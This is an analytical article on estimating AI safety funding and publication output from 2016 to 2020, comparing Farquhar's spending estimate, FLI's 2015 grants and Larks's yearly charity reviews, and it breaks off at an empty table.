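# Measuring AI safety spending and research output, 2016 to 2020

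## The field in 2016 and what there was to measure

AI safety is research on how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Broadly, it includes any work that makes an AI system more dependable, such as testing whether a driverless car can recognise a pedestrian in fog. Those who counted the field's money and papers between 2016 and 2020 used the term more narrowly, for work whose authors say they want to prevent a catastrophe from AI far more capable than anything that existed at the time. One name for such AI was "transformative AI", which Holden Karnofsky roughly defined in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that sets off a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

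The narrow meaning of "AI safety" depends on researchers' motives. Riedel and Deibel, who published a bibliography of the field in December 2020, left out papers that researchers would probably have written even if they were not worried about transformative AI. This rule excludes most research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a neural network misclassifies them. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a spending estimate by Sebastian Farquhar, counted self-described AI safety projects and others that people in the field pointed out to him. It left out verification, auditing and transparency work that people did for other reasons. Both choices were practical, since the wider literature was too large to sift and its budgets were hard to find. As a result, a total for "AI safety" describes a community more than a subject. If two laboratories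 published nearly the same paper on robustness, the count would probably include only the paper from the laboratory that had declared a concern with catastrophe.

In 2014, two institutes, one in California and one in Oxford, did almost all AI safety work and spent $1.75m between them. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme, according to AI Impacts. No statistical office tracked them, so the available evidence comes from people who were mostly trying to advise donors or help researchers find each other's papers.

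### The organisations

Nine organisations recur in the records. The founding years here mostly follow Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*.

- MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and at the end of 2016 its seven research fellows made up the largest research group in the field.
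- FHI opened at Oxford University in 2005 under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* lists long-run strategy, technical AI safety and biotechnology among its subjects, and reports that the institute grew by a third that year.
- CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in 2016 under Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook.
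- CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University, launched in 2013. According to MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), it took several large grants before CSER could begin hiring.
- GCRI, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, is a small American group that works mainly on strategy.
- FLI, the Future of Life Institute, dates from 2014. It held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico in 2015 and then gave out research grants, mostly from a $10m donation by Elon Musk.
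- BERI, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, began in 2017. It supports researchers at other institutions, and until 2019 it also gave away money for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.
- DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, probably had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, most of them new arrivals.
- OpenAI, which started in 2015 as a nonprofit research company, had perhaps one. AI Impacts took both of these staff figures from hearsay about hiring.

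Several of these groups came to rely on Open Philanthropy, a foundation that made AI risk a priority in 2016 and became the field's largest funder. Karnofsky, who helped lead it, wrote that year that Musk was the only other private funder he knew of on a similar scale.

### Why the timing is in question

Much of the early research was mathematics. MIRI's main programme, agent foundations, dealt with idealised reasoners, imaginary agents that mathematicians define exactly and prove theorems about. A typical problem was how such an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. This research did not require neural networks, which are programs that learn a task by adjusting many numbers until their outputs fit the examples. AI Impacts wrote that MIRI's agenda in 2014 placed "little emphasis on deep learning", the training of neural networks with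 many layers. By 2020 papers that trained and tested neural networks were common, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a list of problems for machine-learning researchers, was among the field's best-known publications.

One explanation is that the field did theory because it could not afford experiments until large funders arrived. A theorist needs little beyond a salary, while an experimenter also needs computers and has skills that technology companies pay well for. AI Impacts put the yearly cost of a safety researcher in industry at about $300,000, including computing and overheads, and estimated that someone who moved from a lightly funded nonprofit to OpenAI might cost roughly ten times as much. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier survey with the same title as Karnofsky's essay, put the 2015 budgets of MIRI and FHI at about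 $1m each. Either budget would have paid for three industry researchers and little else.

If this account is right, spending should rise first, and neural-network papers should follow once the money has had time to fund them. The account would look much weaker if the papers multiplied before the money could have reached their authors, or if they came mainly from companies that never depended on grants.

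MIRI also gave intellectual reasons for starting with theory. *MIRI's Approach* argues by analogy that researchers could probably have taken neural networks a long way without any formal theory of probability, but would then have had no way to notice, for instance, what their systems could not learn. MIRI wanted similar tools for systems smarter than people before anyone deployed such systems. If this was the real motive, MIRI would have spent a bigger budget on more mathematics.

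Yet MIRI was short of money too. *MIRI update and fundraising case*, from late 2016, describes a fundraiser in which 251 donors gave $589,248 towards a target of $750,000. Later gifts made up the difference, but MIRI still called itself "fairly funding-constrained". By then some of its staff had turned towards machine learning, which Open Philanthropy gave as one of its reasons for a grant to the institute. At least one theoretical group therefore began to change direction while funds were tight. This is some evidence against the view that lack of money alone had held experiments back, though it is a single case, and planning experiments costs much less than running them.

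A shortage of people could have had the same effect as a shortage of money, because an organisation with money can hire a machine-learning researcher only if one is willing to come. Karnofsky observed in 2016 that few people at the safety organisations had much experience in mainstream machine learning, and that the mainstream field gave its own researchers little incentive to work on safety. Contact between the two groups was recent. MIRI reported in July 2015 that two major conferences, IJCAI and NIPS, would hold sessions or workshops on AI safety for the first time.

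Richard Ngo's *What just happened* (2026), a critical history of the field by a former DeepMind researcher, describes a different role for money. Ngo argues that Open Philanthropy favoured prestigious institutions over MIRI, and that its choices shaped what people now regard as alignment research, meaning work on giving AI systems the goals that their designers intend. In his account, the funder not only relieved a shortage but also chose which kind of research would grow. A rise in spending followed by a rise in neural-network papers would fit both his account and the simpler one about the cost of experiments, so the order of events is not enough to choose between them.

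Money and papers do not necessarily move together. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a later attempt to chart the field's events, grants and publications, found funding and research attention "systematically out of sync". The gap was especially wide in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, where attention was far ahead of recorded funding.

### What the figures count

A commitment is money that a funder has promised. Funders usually record the full sum on the date of the award, even if they pay it out over several years. Spending is money that an organisation used in a given year. The two can differ greatly. OpenAI's backers pledged $1bn at its launch, but Ngo, relying on a TechCrunch report, says they eventually donated $133m.

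Money can also pass through more than one funder. Musk and Open Philanthropy gave to FLI, and FLI passed part of this on to a strategy centre at FHI. Adding FLI's grants to FHI's budget counts that part twice. AI Impacts tried to avoid this mistake but was not sure that it had always succeeded.

An organisation's runway, which is its cash and pledged funding divided by its budget for the next year, links commitments to spending. A charity with $3m in hand and an annual budget of $1.5m has a runway of two years. During that time it can keep publishing, or even publish more, without any new commitment appearing in the records.

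AI safety research can be divided into technical safety and meta safety. Technical safety concerns how AI systems are designed and understood, such as how a system might learn what people want or how it behaves in conditions that its training did not cover. Riedel and Deibel use "meta safety" for research on forecasting, governance, policy and strategy. Philosophy can fall into either category. They count a puzzle about rational choice as technical if it bears on how to design an AI system, and as meta if it bears on how people ought to deploy one.

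Within technical safety, a neural-network safety paper trains, tests or analyses neural networks, and an empirical paper reports observations or experiments. Many papers are both, but some are only one. For example, a researcher might run an experiment to check whether a simple statistical model recovers volunteers' preferences from their choices, without using a neural network. A paper that proves a limit on how far a network's output can move when its input changes slightly is about neural networks but contains no experiment. The argument about money concerns the cost of experiments, but it is supposed to explain the spread of neural networks in the field, and a count of one kind of paper is at best a rough substitute for a count of the other. Riedel and Deibel's bibliography separates only technical from meta safety, so its published totals give neither count.

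Lag is the time between a change in funding and the change in published research that it causes. It is hard to measure because it is hard to know which papers the money caused. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) awarded its first grants in 2015, and AI Impacts assumed that the recipients spent none of the money that year and 37% of it in 2016. Yet the *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) lists 43 published, peer-reviewed papers by grant recipients. Peer review takes months, so some of those papers probably came from work that began before the money arrived. Treating them all as results of the grants would suggest a lag of a year or less.

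### One grant, four dates

Spending figures depend heavily on the choice of date, as an invented example shows. In November 2016, a foundation awards $3m to a professor to study whether a neural network can learn a task from people's preferences. The foundation records the whole sum under that month in its public database.

The university takes a while to open an account, and the first half of the money arrives in February 2017. The professor advertises for staff, and a postdoctoral researcher and an engineer start in September. The second half of the money arrives early in 2018. The team spends the first eight months of that year on its experiment and in October posts a preprint, a paper not yet peer reviewed. One conference rejects the paper, and another publishes it in July 2019.

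Someone estimating the field's yearly spending would not have the professor's accounts, so they would have to assume a schedule. AI Impacts' schedule for the FLI grants put no spending in the year of the award, 37% in the next year, 31% in the year after that and 32% later. Applied to this grant, it gives no spending in 2016, $1.11m in 2017, $0.93m in 2018 and $0.96m afterwards. A team that started work in September may have spent much less than the 2017 figure. AI Impacts warned that a schedule based on the total will be wrong for individual grants.

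| Source | Event that sets the date | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Funder's grant database | Award of the full $3m | 2016 |
| Estimate of yearly spending | Largest yearly share of the money | 2017 |
| Yearly review that includes preprints | Appearance of the preprint | 2018 |
| Bibliography on Riedel and Deibel's rule | Conference publication | 2019 |

All four dates are correct, but comparing the grant database with the bibliography gives a lag of three years, while comparing the spending estimate with the yearly review gives a lag of one. The actual interval from award to preprint was 23 months. Counting in whole years also introduces error. If the foundation had made its decision eight weeks later, the award would have been dated 2017 and every lag measured from it would have been a year shorter.

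The date the bibliography gives this paper also depends on when someone consults it. Riedel and Deibel date a preprint by its first appearance and change the date once a journal or conference publishes it, so at the end of 2018 this one would have been listed under 2018. They mention a real example, "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper that had been available since at least 2017 but that they list under 2020.

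Tracing the paper back to the grant is even harder. Riedel and Deibel credit a paper to an organisation if an author gives it as an affiliation or the text acknowledges its funding. The professor's paper would therefore count for her research centre if the centre was on their list. The foundation would not appear, because the list covers organisations with their own safety focus, not outside funders. BERI does not ask the researchers it helps to mention its support, so much of its help goes unmentioned in their papers. If the same team had worked at DeepMind, there would have been no award to look up. The company would have paid the salaries from its own budget, an outsider would have had to guess the cost, and the first firm date would have been the preprint's.

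## A 2017 estimate of spending from 2014 to 2017

Sebastian Farquhar published his estimate of AI safety spending on 1 February 2017, and AI Impacts, a small project that studies the future of AI, republished it later that month. He estimated that the field spent $1.75m in 2014, $3.28m in 2015 and $6.56m in 2016, and forecast $10.5m for 2017. By his estimate, spending grew by 87% in 2015, doubled in 2016 and would grow by 60% in 2017. He tried to count money spent rather than money committed. FLI, whose grants make up a large part of the 2016 figure, funded the research project behind the estimate.

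| $ million | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety, universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical safety, industry | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical safety, nonprofits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.26 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

The 2017 column is lower than the $10.5m forecast because Farquhar gave two totals for that year, which differ mainly over one charity.

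### How Farquhar built the totals

Farquhar listed programmes and gave each a yearly budget. He wrote of more than 50 organisations, but his budgets cover 45 programmes at about 33 institutions. Of the 45 programmes, 34 are projects that FLI chose to fund in 2015. Where an organisation worked only partly on AI safety, he estimated the relevant proportion from its mix of projects. He counted GCRI, for example, as $0.04m of the 2016 total, one year's share of its FLI grant.

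Some of the inputs are much more reliable than others. The main figures for MIRI come from its own September fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2016). The $0.8m for FHI in 2015 came from a conversation. Companies did not publish what they spent on safety, so Farquhar guessed how many researchers worked on it and multiplied by his figure of $300,000 per researcher per year. He counted in full-time equivalents, so two people who each spent half their time on safety counted as one researcher.

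For 2016, Farquhar estimated $1.0m for DeepMind, $0.45m for OpenAI and $0.15m for Google Brain, another Google AI research group. At $300,000 per researcher, those sums would pay for 3.3, 1.5 and 0.5 researchers, which fits his guesses of 3 to 4 at DeepMind and 0.5 to 1.5 at OpenAI and Google Brain. He based the DeepMind figure on one established researcher and three new hires, and the OpenAI figure on one person who perhaps worked on safety full-time and another who perhaps did so half-time.

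He also seems to have counted MIRI's FLI grant twice. He entered MIRI's whole 2016 budget of $1.75m and then added $0.09m for the grant, but MIRI had said in *MIRI's 2015 Winter Fundraiser* that FLI grants would cover about $100,000 of that budget. The error is only about 1% of the year's total.

### FLI's grants of 2015

Elon Musk announced his $10m gift to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in January 2015. According to CSER (2015), most of it was for technical work on AI and the rest for fields such as economics, law and ethics. FLI then invited proposals, and its *2015 Annual Report* (2016) records that 300 researchers asked for $105m. On 1 July FLI named 37 winning teams, which were to share about $7m over up to three years. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that FLI kept the other $4m of Musk's money for whichever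 areas came to look most promising.

Musk capped his contribution to this first round at $6m and required FLI to pay it out at $2m a year for three years. Projects of one or two years would have left part of the later money unused. Open Philanthropy added $1.186m, which allowed for shorter projects, and also asked some applicants to spread their work over a longer period.

The applicants asked for about 15 times what FLI awarded, but money may not have been the only shortage. Open Philanthropy's staff, who had access to the proposals, thought the applications were strong overall but found significantly fewer very strong ones than FLI's polling of its reviewers had led them to expect.

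Even the size of the programme is a little uncertain. The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) annual report gives $7.1m, but the 37 grants it lists add up to $6.70m, and FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page gives $6.5m.

Under Farquhar's schedule, none of the $7.1m falls in 2015, $2.63m (37%) falls in 2016, $2.20m in 2017 and $2.27m in later years. The 2016 amount equals 80% of the $3.28m rise in the field's spending that year. If the total is $6.5m instead, the 2016 amount is $2.41m, or 73% of the rise.

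Both percentages are somewhat too high, because Farquhar did not apply the schedule to every grant. He left out three grants, on the regulation of autonomous systems, autonomous weapons and the future of work, in keeping with his decision to exclude near-term policy. He also treated the largest grant separately, which was $1.5m for the Strategic AI Research Centre, a joint venture of Oxford and Cambridge. He listed the centre as spending $0.13m in 2015 and $0.5m in 2016. In his entries, spending from FLI's grants rises from $0.13m in 2015 to about $2.3m in 2016, an increase that accounts for 66% of the field's growth in 2016. Industry accounts for another 27%.

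So the doubling in 2016 depends heavily on an assumption about when a few dozen research teams spent their money. FLI spent $2.9m in 2015, including about $2.6m (89%) on research grants. Most of these payments were first instalments. The universities may have spent the money later, and Farquhar delayed his schedule because grants usually take several months to pass through university bureaucracies. But FLI expected most of the projects to start by September 2015.

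Farquhar's schedule puts none of a grant in 2015 and nearly two-thirds after 2016, which could be far off for some recipients. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) planned to use a $49,310 FLI grant for a year of work beginning that September, which would put about a third of the money in 2015 and the rest in 2016. The schedule fits MIRI better, since it puts $92,500 of MIRI's main FLI grant of $250,000 in 2016, close to the $100,000 that MIRI expected.

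The year of fastest growth depends on the schedule assumed for the grants. Farquhar applied his percentages to grants totalling $4.88m. If all of them had begun in September 2015 and run evenly for three years, the teams would have spent $0.54m in 2015 and $1.63m in 2016, whereas Farquhar estimates nothing in 2015 and $1.81m in 2016. The field's totals would become $3.82m and $6.38m. Spending would then have grown by a factor of 2.18 in 2015 and only 1.67 in 2016. Growth over the two years together would fall only slightly, from a factor of 3.75 to 3.65. Actual spending was probably between the two schedules, since some universities must have been slow to start.

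Farquhar may also have counted some of FLI's spending later than it occurred. His 2016 entries for FLI's own outreach and conferences, $0.03m and $0.05m, match 37% of what FLI spent on them in 2015. If he did apply the schedule to this spending, the 2015 total is about $0.23m too low.

Publication counts do not show whether the grants were spent earlier than on Farquhar's schedule. The recipients had more than 40 academic publications by the end of 2016, and the Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) credits them with 33 papers in 2017. Farquhar's schedule implies that they produced over half of these papers with little more than a third of the money. Earlier spending would explain this, but so would papers begun before the grants or a change in how FLI counted.

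### What an industry researcher cost

Farquhar described the $300,000 as a very loose approximation. Halving it lowers the 2016 total to $5.76m, and doubling it raises the total to $8.16m.

| Cost per industry researcher | 2015 total | 2016 total | Growth in 2015 | Growth in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $2.93m | $5.76m | 1.67 | 1.97 |
| $300,000 | $3.28m | $6.56m | 1.87 | 2.00 |
| $600,000 | $3.98m | $8.16m | 2.27 | 2.05 |

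A different cost per researcher barely changes the growth factor for 2016, because it raises or lowers spending in both 2015 and 2016. It changes the factor for 2015 more, because Farquhar's estimate includes no industry spending in 2014. Industry's share of technical spending in 2016 changes the most. It is 34% in his estimate, 21% at half the cost per researcher, and 51% at double.

The real cost of a researcher was probably higher at OpenAI, at least for its best-known staff. MIT Technology Review's *AI experts' salaries are topping $1 million* reports, citing OpenAI's tax filing, that OpenAI paid one researcher over $1.9m in 2016 and another more than $800,000 for part of the year. OpenAI spent $11m that year, including over $7m on salaries and benefits. At that ratio, a researcher costing $300,000 in total would have received about $190,000 in salary and benefits. But the filing covers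 all of OpenAI's research, and the highest earners may not have worked on safety.

The estimate also depends on who counts as a safety researcher. Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* reports that DeepMind's staff and related costs were £104.7m ($137m) in 2016, more than twice the 2015 figure. Farquhar's $1.0m for DeepMind is less than 1% of the 2016 costs. If 2% had gone on safety, his entry would have been $2.7m, and the field's total would have risen by about as much as it does when the cost per researcher doubles.

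The date of the hires, however, suggests that $1.0m is too high for DeepMind's spending in 2016. That sum would pay more than three people for a full year, but Farquhar noted that most of DeepMind's new safety researchers arrived right at the end of 2016. Business Insider named three recruits, Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega, and Krakovna described her job at DeepMind as recent in a Future of Life Institute podcast about the events of 2016. If the three worked for two months of that year and one colleague worked for all of it, DeepMind spent $0.45m. The field's total would then fall to $6.01m and its growth factor to 1.83, and some of the increase would move into 2017.

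Recruitment by companies can also raise measured spending without adding anyone to the field. Farquhar mentioned that several key researchers had moved from nonprofits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI. One of them, Leike, joined the Future of Humanity Institute in 2016 before moving to DeepMind, and he remained an associate of the institute. Krakovna had co-founded FLI, where unpaid directors and volunteers did most of the leadership and administration, so her earlier work there probably added nothing to Farquhar's spending figures. Ortega, who had a doctorate in machine learning from Cambridge, may have been new to the field.

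MIRI's budget shows roughly how large this effect could be. For 2016, MIRI planned to spend $700,000 on wages and benefits for its existing researchers and contractors, including six research fellows, so each fellow cost less than $120,000 on average. If one fellow had left for DeepMind, measured spending would have risen by at least $180,000 while the number of researchers stayed the same. If MIRI had then hired a replacement at the same pay, the field would have gained one researcher and $300,000 of spending.

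The gap in spending per researcher between nonprofits and companies looks much smaller once overheads are included. MIRI's 2016 budget, which also covered administrators, an office and workshops, comes to $250,000 for each of its seven technical staff. The tenfold rise in spending that Farquhar describes when a researcher moves to OpenAI applies only to someone who had very little funding before. He also thought it conceivable that a researcher at DeepMind was ten times as valuable as the same person elsewhere. If so, the rise in spending would understate the gain.

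### The forecast for 2017

Farquhar called his 2017 figures "a very loose guess". The figures in his table add up to $9.09m, while the $10.5m total appears with a chart. The chart includes an assumed $1m budget for the Center for Applied Rationality, a charity that teaches reasoning skills, but the table does not. He did not explain the remaining $0.4m difference.

His 2016 total included only $0.04m for the same charity, its share of an FLI grant, although he reported that it spent $920,000 in 2015. About a quarter of the forecast rise to $10.5m therefore comes from counting more of an existing organisation's spending. Without this change, and using the table's total, the growth factor for 2017 is 1.39 instead of 1.60.

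Three new university programmes account for more than half of the remaining rise. Farquhar's estimate includes $0.5m each for CHAI, the Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge and an ethics programme at Carnegie Mellon University. He had not interviewed the centres to check how fast they could grow, and he warned that slow hiring would hold spending down. His published table lists the Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon programmes under outreach, apparently because he swapped the labels for ethics and outreach.

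He also left out a centre planned by Yoshua Bengio, a leading deep learning researcher, and FLI's second round of grants, although he knew both were coming. He thought funding might drop sharply after 2017 because the academic grants that supported FHI and FLI's recipients would end in 2018.

### Where the money went

In 2014 FHI spent $0.80m, mainly on strategy, and MIRI spent $0.95m on a technical agenda with little deep learning. By 2016 technical safety made up 71% of spending and strategy 23%. Farquhar wrote that strategy budgets had grown by about 20% that year, but his entries show a 61% increase, mostly because of the new Oxford and Cambridge centre.

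The division between strategy and technical work is rough, because he put all of FHI under strategy even though its staff also did technical research in 2016. They and a DeepMind researcher published a method for interrupting a learning system without teaching it to avoid interruption. They also ran an internship programme on AI safety and machine learning and met DeepMind's researchers every week.

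Farquhar's labels for individual programmes are more useful for tracing the move towards neural networks. One label was deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. He entered nothing under it for 2014, $0.70m for 2015 and $1.65m for 2016. All but $0.05m of the 2016 sum was for DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain, which paid their researchers from their own budgets. These entries rest on guessed staff numbers, and Farquhar labelled whole teams, not particular papers. If he was roughly right, grants for AI safety contributed little to the first growth in spending on neural-network safety.

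FLI's grants mostly supported other kinds of research. Open Philanthropy thought deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. Only one of the 37 project titles mentions a deep network ("Understanding when a deep network is going to be wrong"), and that project received $121,642, less than 2% of the money listed. However, a project on detecting failures in AI systems might well have used neural networks without mentioning them in its title.

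Open Philanthropy suspected that the competition's terms were partly responsible. FLI had advised finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between the rounds, perhaps because a grant that small did not justify a long application. If so, small grants may have kept deep-learning researchers away even though the fund as a whole was the largest the field had seen.

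MIRI's largest FLI grant paid for simplified models of AI systems and for work on their mathematical foundations. In September 2016, MIRI announced that it would spend about half of its research time on a new agenda focused on machine-learning systems. Its budget grew by only 6% that year, so Farquhar's figures barely reflect the change.

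## Budgets in the yearly charity reviews

Farquhar's estimate ended with a forecast for 2017. For later years, the best record of what individual organisations spent comes from a donor writing under the name Larks, who was deciding where to give. In December 2016, Larks compared the charities that worked on AI risk in a long post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Larks published a new comparison every December until 2021.

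Larks worked in investment and borrowed the method from securities analysts, who study what a company has produced and ask whether its shares are worth their price. Larks read research that each organisation had published over the year and asked whether it was worth what the organisation had spent. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, does something similar for global health, but it can estimate how many years of life a programme adds. Nobody could measure how far a paper on AI reduced the risk of catastrophe, so Larks had to rely on personal judgement of the papers, which was less certain than the budget figures.

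In 2018, Larks compared GCRI with CSER, since both studied several kinds of catastrophe and mostly wrote about strategy. Larks was not sure that GCRI had produced less than CSER overall. GCRI had spent about $140,000 that year, while CSER's annual budget was about $1m. Larks donated to GCRI.

Dividing output by budget gives the average return on an organisation's money, but donors want to know how much an additional dollar would produce. Larks expected very small organisations to become less productive as they grew, because their founders are often willing to work for little or nothing at first and have few colleagues to coordinate. GCRI fitted this expectation in 2019, when its spending rose to $250,000 but its output fell. GCRI attributed the fall partly to publication dates and partly to a greater emphasis on quality. Because founders may work for little pay, a small budget can also understate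 the work behind a paper.

### How Larks gathered the figures

Larks got most of the figures by asking the organisations for them, and the answers varied in quality. In 2018 CHAI sent detailed accounts, while CSER sent what Larks called "very rough numbers". Larks also showed drafts to four of the organisations in 2017 and ten in 2018, which gave their staff a chance to correct mistakes.

Larks disclosed a summer fellowship at MIRI and friendships at most of the organisations, and in the 2021 review told readers to assume a possible conflict of interest with every organisation covered. These ties could easily have affected Larks's opinion of a paper, but are less likely to have affected a budget total that came from the organisation itself.

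Timing is a bigger problem for the totals because Larks published in December, before the year's accounts had closed. Each figure for the current year was therefore partly a forecast. The 2016 review puts MIRI's spending that year at $1.75m, exactly the budget MIRI had announced a year earlier. MIRI may have spent what it planned, or it may have repeated the budgeted figure when Larks asked.

From 2019 on, the reviews usually give spending for both the previous year and the current one. The table below uses the latest figure Larks gave for each year, in thousands of dollars.

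| $ thousand | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 1,650 | 1,750 | 1,900 | 3,750 | 6,050 | 7,500 |
| BERI | – | – | – | – | 3,500 | 3,120 |
| CHAI | – | – | – | 1,450 | 2,000 | 1,650 |
| Ought | – | – | – | 500 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | – | – | – | 837 | 1,400 | 1,100 |
| GCRI | 98 | 170 | 117 | 140 | 250 | 300 |
| AI Impacts | – | – | 60 | 90 | 315 | 280 |

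A dash means that Larks gave no figure, though the organization may still have spent money. CHAI, for example, opened in 2016 but has no entry before 2018. Ought is a San Francisco nonprofit, founded in 2018, that studies how to break hard questions into easier ones so that people can check an AI system's answers. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London institute, was called the Foundational Research Institute until 2020. Its 2018 figure covers the foundation it belonged to. The AI Impacts figure for 2017 is an annual budget.

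MIRI had the largest budget in the table, and its spending more than quadrupled between 2016 and 2020. The fastest growth came in 2018, when spending nearly doubled. Larks wrote that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" that year, because it had decided to keep most of its results private. Anyone looking for a steady relation between money and papers would have to treat MIRI separately.

GCRI's spending fell by about a third in 2017, when its grants from the US Department of Homeland Security ended. Evidently not all of its funding came from donors worried about AI, and some of its work was on nuclear war and asteroids. The table gives whole budgets, so it overstates what organisations like GCRI spent on AI safety. The rows also overlap, because $600,000 of the $1.6m that BERI gave away in the year to November 2019 went to MIRI.

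### Later corrections

The 2021 review repeats the 2020 spending figures for MIRI, CHAI, GCRI and Ought. It lowers the figure for AI Impacts from $300,000 to $280,000.

The 2019 figures changed more. In December 2019 Larks reported that Ought had spent $1.0m that year, but a year later gave the figure as $1.2m. The Center on Long-Term Risk's figure rose from $1.125m to about $1.4m, which the centre attributed to exchange rates and unexpected costs, especially for travel and its move to Britain. A December figure could therefore be too low by about a fifth. MIRI's figures for 2016 and 2017 both come from reviews published before the year ended, and Larks did not report them again. The 2018 figures for MIRI and CHAI come from the following year's review and are probably more reliable.

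MIRI's spending grew enough after 2017 that the growth would still be clear despite a 20% error, but an error of that size could easily hide or exaggerate a change like the 9% rise between 2016 and 2017.

### The British institutes

CSER and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which does philosophy and economics at Oxford, reported their spending in pounds, mostly by academic year. CSER spent £789,000 in 2017–18, £801,000 in 2018–19 and £854,000 in 2019–20. GPI spent £600,000 in 2018–19, £850,000 in 2019–20 and £1.0m in 2020–21. Neither spent its whole budget on AI safety. Larks estimated in 2017 that CSER spent a little less than half of its budget on AI, and described GPI's research as relevant to AI safety but not directly about it.

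Adding these figures to the dollar table would require choosing an exchange rate and splitting each academic year between two calendar years. The split matters especially for 2020, because the 2019–20 academic year includes several months before the pandemic reached Britain.

Larks's reviews appear to give some of CSER's spending in the wrong currency. The 2021 review lists CSER's 2020 spending as $854,000. CSER had reported £854,000 for 2019–20, worth about $1.1m, so the dollar sign is almost certainly a mistake. The same review lists CSER's 2021 spending as $1.3m, which may also be in pounds, since CSER had planned to spend £1.2m in 2020–21.

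The only figure for FHI is £1.1m for 2016. Larks converted it to $1.38m at about $1.25 to the pound, close to the December rate. The pound was worth more than $1.40 for most of the first half of the year, so FHI's spending in dollars was probably somewhat higher than $1.38m.

### Plans and results

Larks usually reported each organisation's plan for the coming year, and the next review shows what happened. The plans matter because people outside an organisation often have no other information.

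| $ thousand | Plan for 2019 | Spent in 2019 | Plan for 2020 | Spent in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 4,800 | 6,050 | 6,800 | 7,500 |
| CHAI | 3,000 | 2,000 | 2,150 | 1,650 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 925 | 1,400 | 995 | 1,100 |
| Ought | 1,000 | 1,200 | 2,500 | 1,200 |
| GCRI | 500 | 250 | 250 | 300 |
| AI Impacts | 360 | 315 | 325 | 280 |

MIRI increased its spending faster than it expected. In December 2017 it aimed to spend $3.5m in 2019, including on new researchers and an engineering team. It passed that level in 2018, and in 2019 it spent 73% more than the original target. It also exceeded its revised plan for 2019, though that plan left out a possible office purchase. MIRI overspent again in 2020, when it paid for places outside Berkeley where its researchers could live and work together during the pandemic.

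Ought's spending plan for 2020 was off by the largest percentage. Ought expected to spend about $2.5m but spent $1.2m, because it hired more slowly than planned and stopped running experiments with human participants. GCRI's figure for 2019 was aspirational, since it depended on raising $1.5m to cover three years.

In 2020 the university centres all spent less than planned. CHAI underspent its budget by 23%. CSER had planned £1.1m for 2019–20 and spent 22% less, and GPI had planned £1.4m and spent 39% less. According to the reviews, all three shortfalls were largely due to the pandemic.

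The pandemic is probably not the whole explanation. CHAI spent a third less than planned in 2019, before the pandemic began. GPI's academic year was about five months old when the pandemic reached Britain. If GPI had spent at the planned rate until the middle of March, its monthly spending would then have had to fall by almost three-quarters for the total to be £850,000. Such a large drop is unlikely because the institute's main cost was presumably salaries. GPI was probably behind schedule before the pandemic, unless it had planned most of its hiring for the second half of the year.

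Slow hiring, which Farquhar had expected at new university centres, would explain much of this. Oxford's rules slowed GPI further by requiring it to have the money for a researcher's whole contract of four or five years before hiring them. Larks also thought that a lack of suitable people limited FHI more than a lack of money did. Independent organisations could have the same trouble, as Ought did. After being promised more money, these groups could take a year or more to expand their research staff.

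### Runway

Larks calculated each organisation's runway to judge how urgently it needed donations. In 2018 Larks used the next year's budget minus any yearly funding that a donor had already committed. From 2019 Larks used the whole budget and described the result as "a very naïve calculation". Several organisations had offered more elaborate estimates of their own, but Larks wanted figures that were comparable across organisations.

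Charities like large reserves because they protect staff from a bad year of fundraising. Larks thought donors should want smaller ones, since unspent money doesn't fund research and a charity with large reserves has less reason to listen to its donors. Larks considered one year of reserves sufficient in 2018 and about 18 months sufficient in 2019.

The estimated runway depends heavily on the organisation's spending plan for the next year. At the end of 2018 AI Impacts had just over $400,000. It planned to spend $360,000 in 2019, which gave it a runway of a little over a year, but at its 2018 rate of spending the money would have lasted more than four years. Ought had $1.8m at the end of 2019, or about 0.7 years of its planned spending. Its actual spending fell so far short of the plan that the same money would have covered 18 months. An organisation that plans to expand quickly will look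 short of money on this measure even if it never expands.

Runway was a poor measure for some university institutes. GPI told Larks that the concept meant little when it had to fund several years of a post in advance. CSER could say only that its grants would start to run out in early 2021 and the last would end by mid-2024.

The reserves also make it possible to estimate how much new money an organisation received. If an organisation's cash and pledges rose by $1m in a year when it spent $2m, it must have raised about $3m. The next table applies this calculation to 2020.

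| $ million | Cash and pledges, late 2019 | Spent in 2020 | Cash and pledges, late 2020 | Implied new money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
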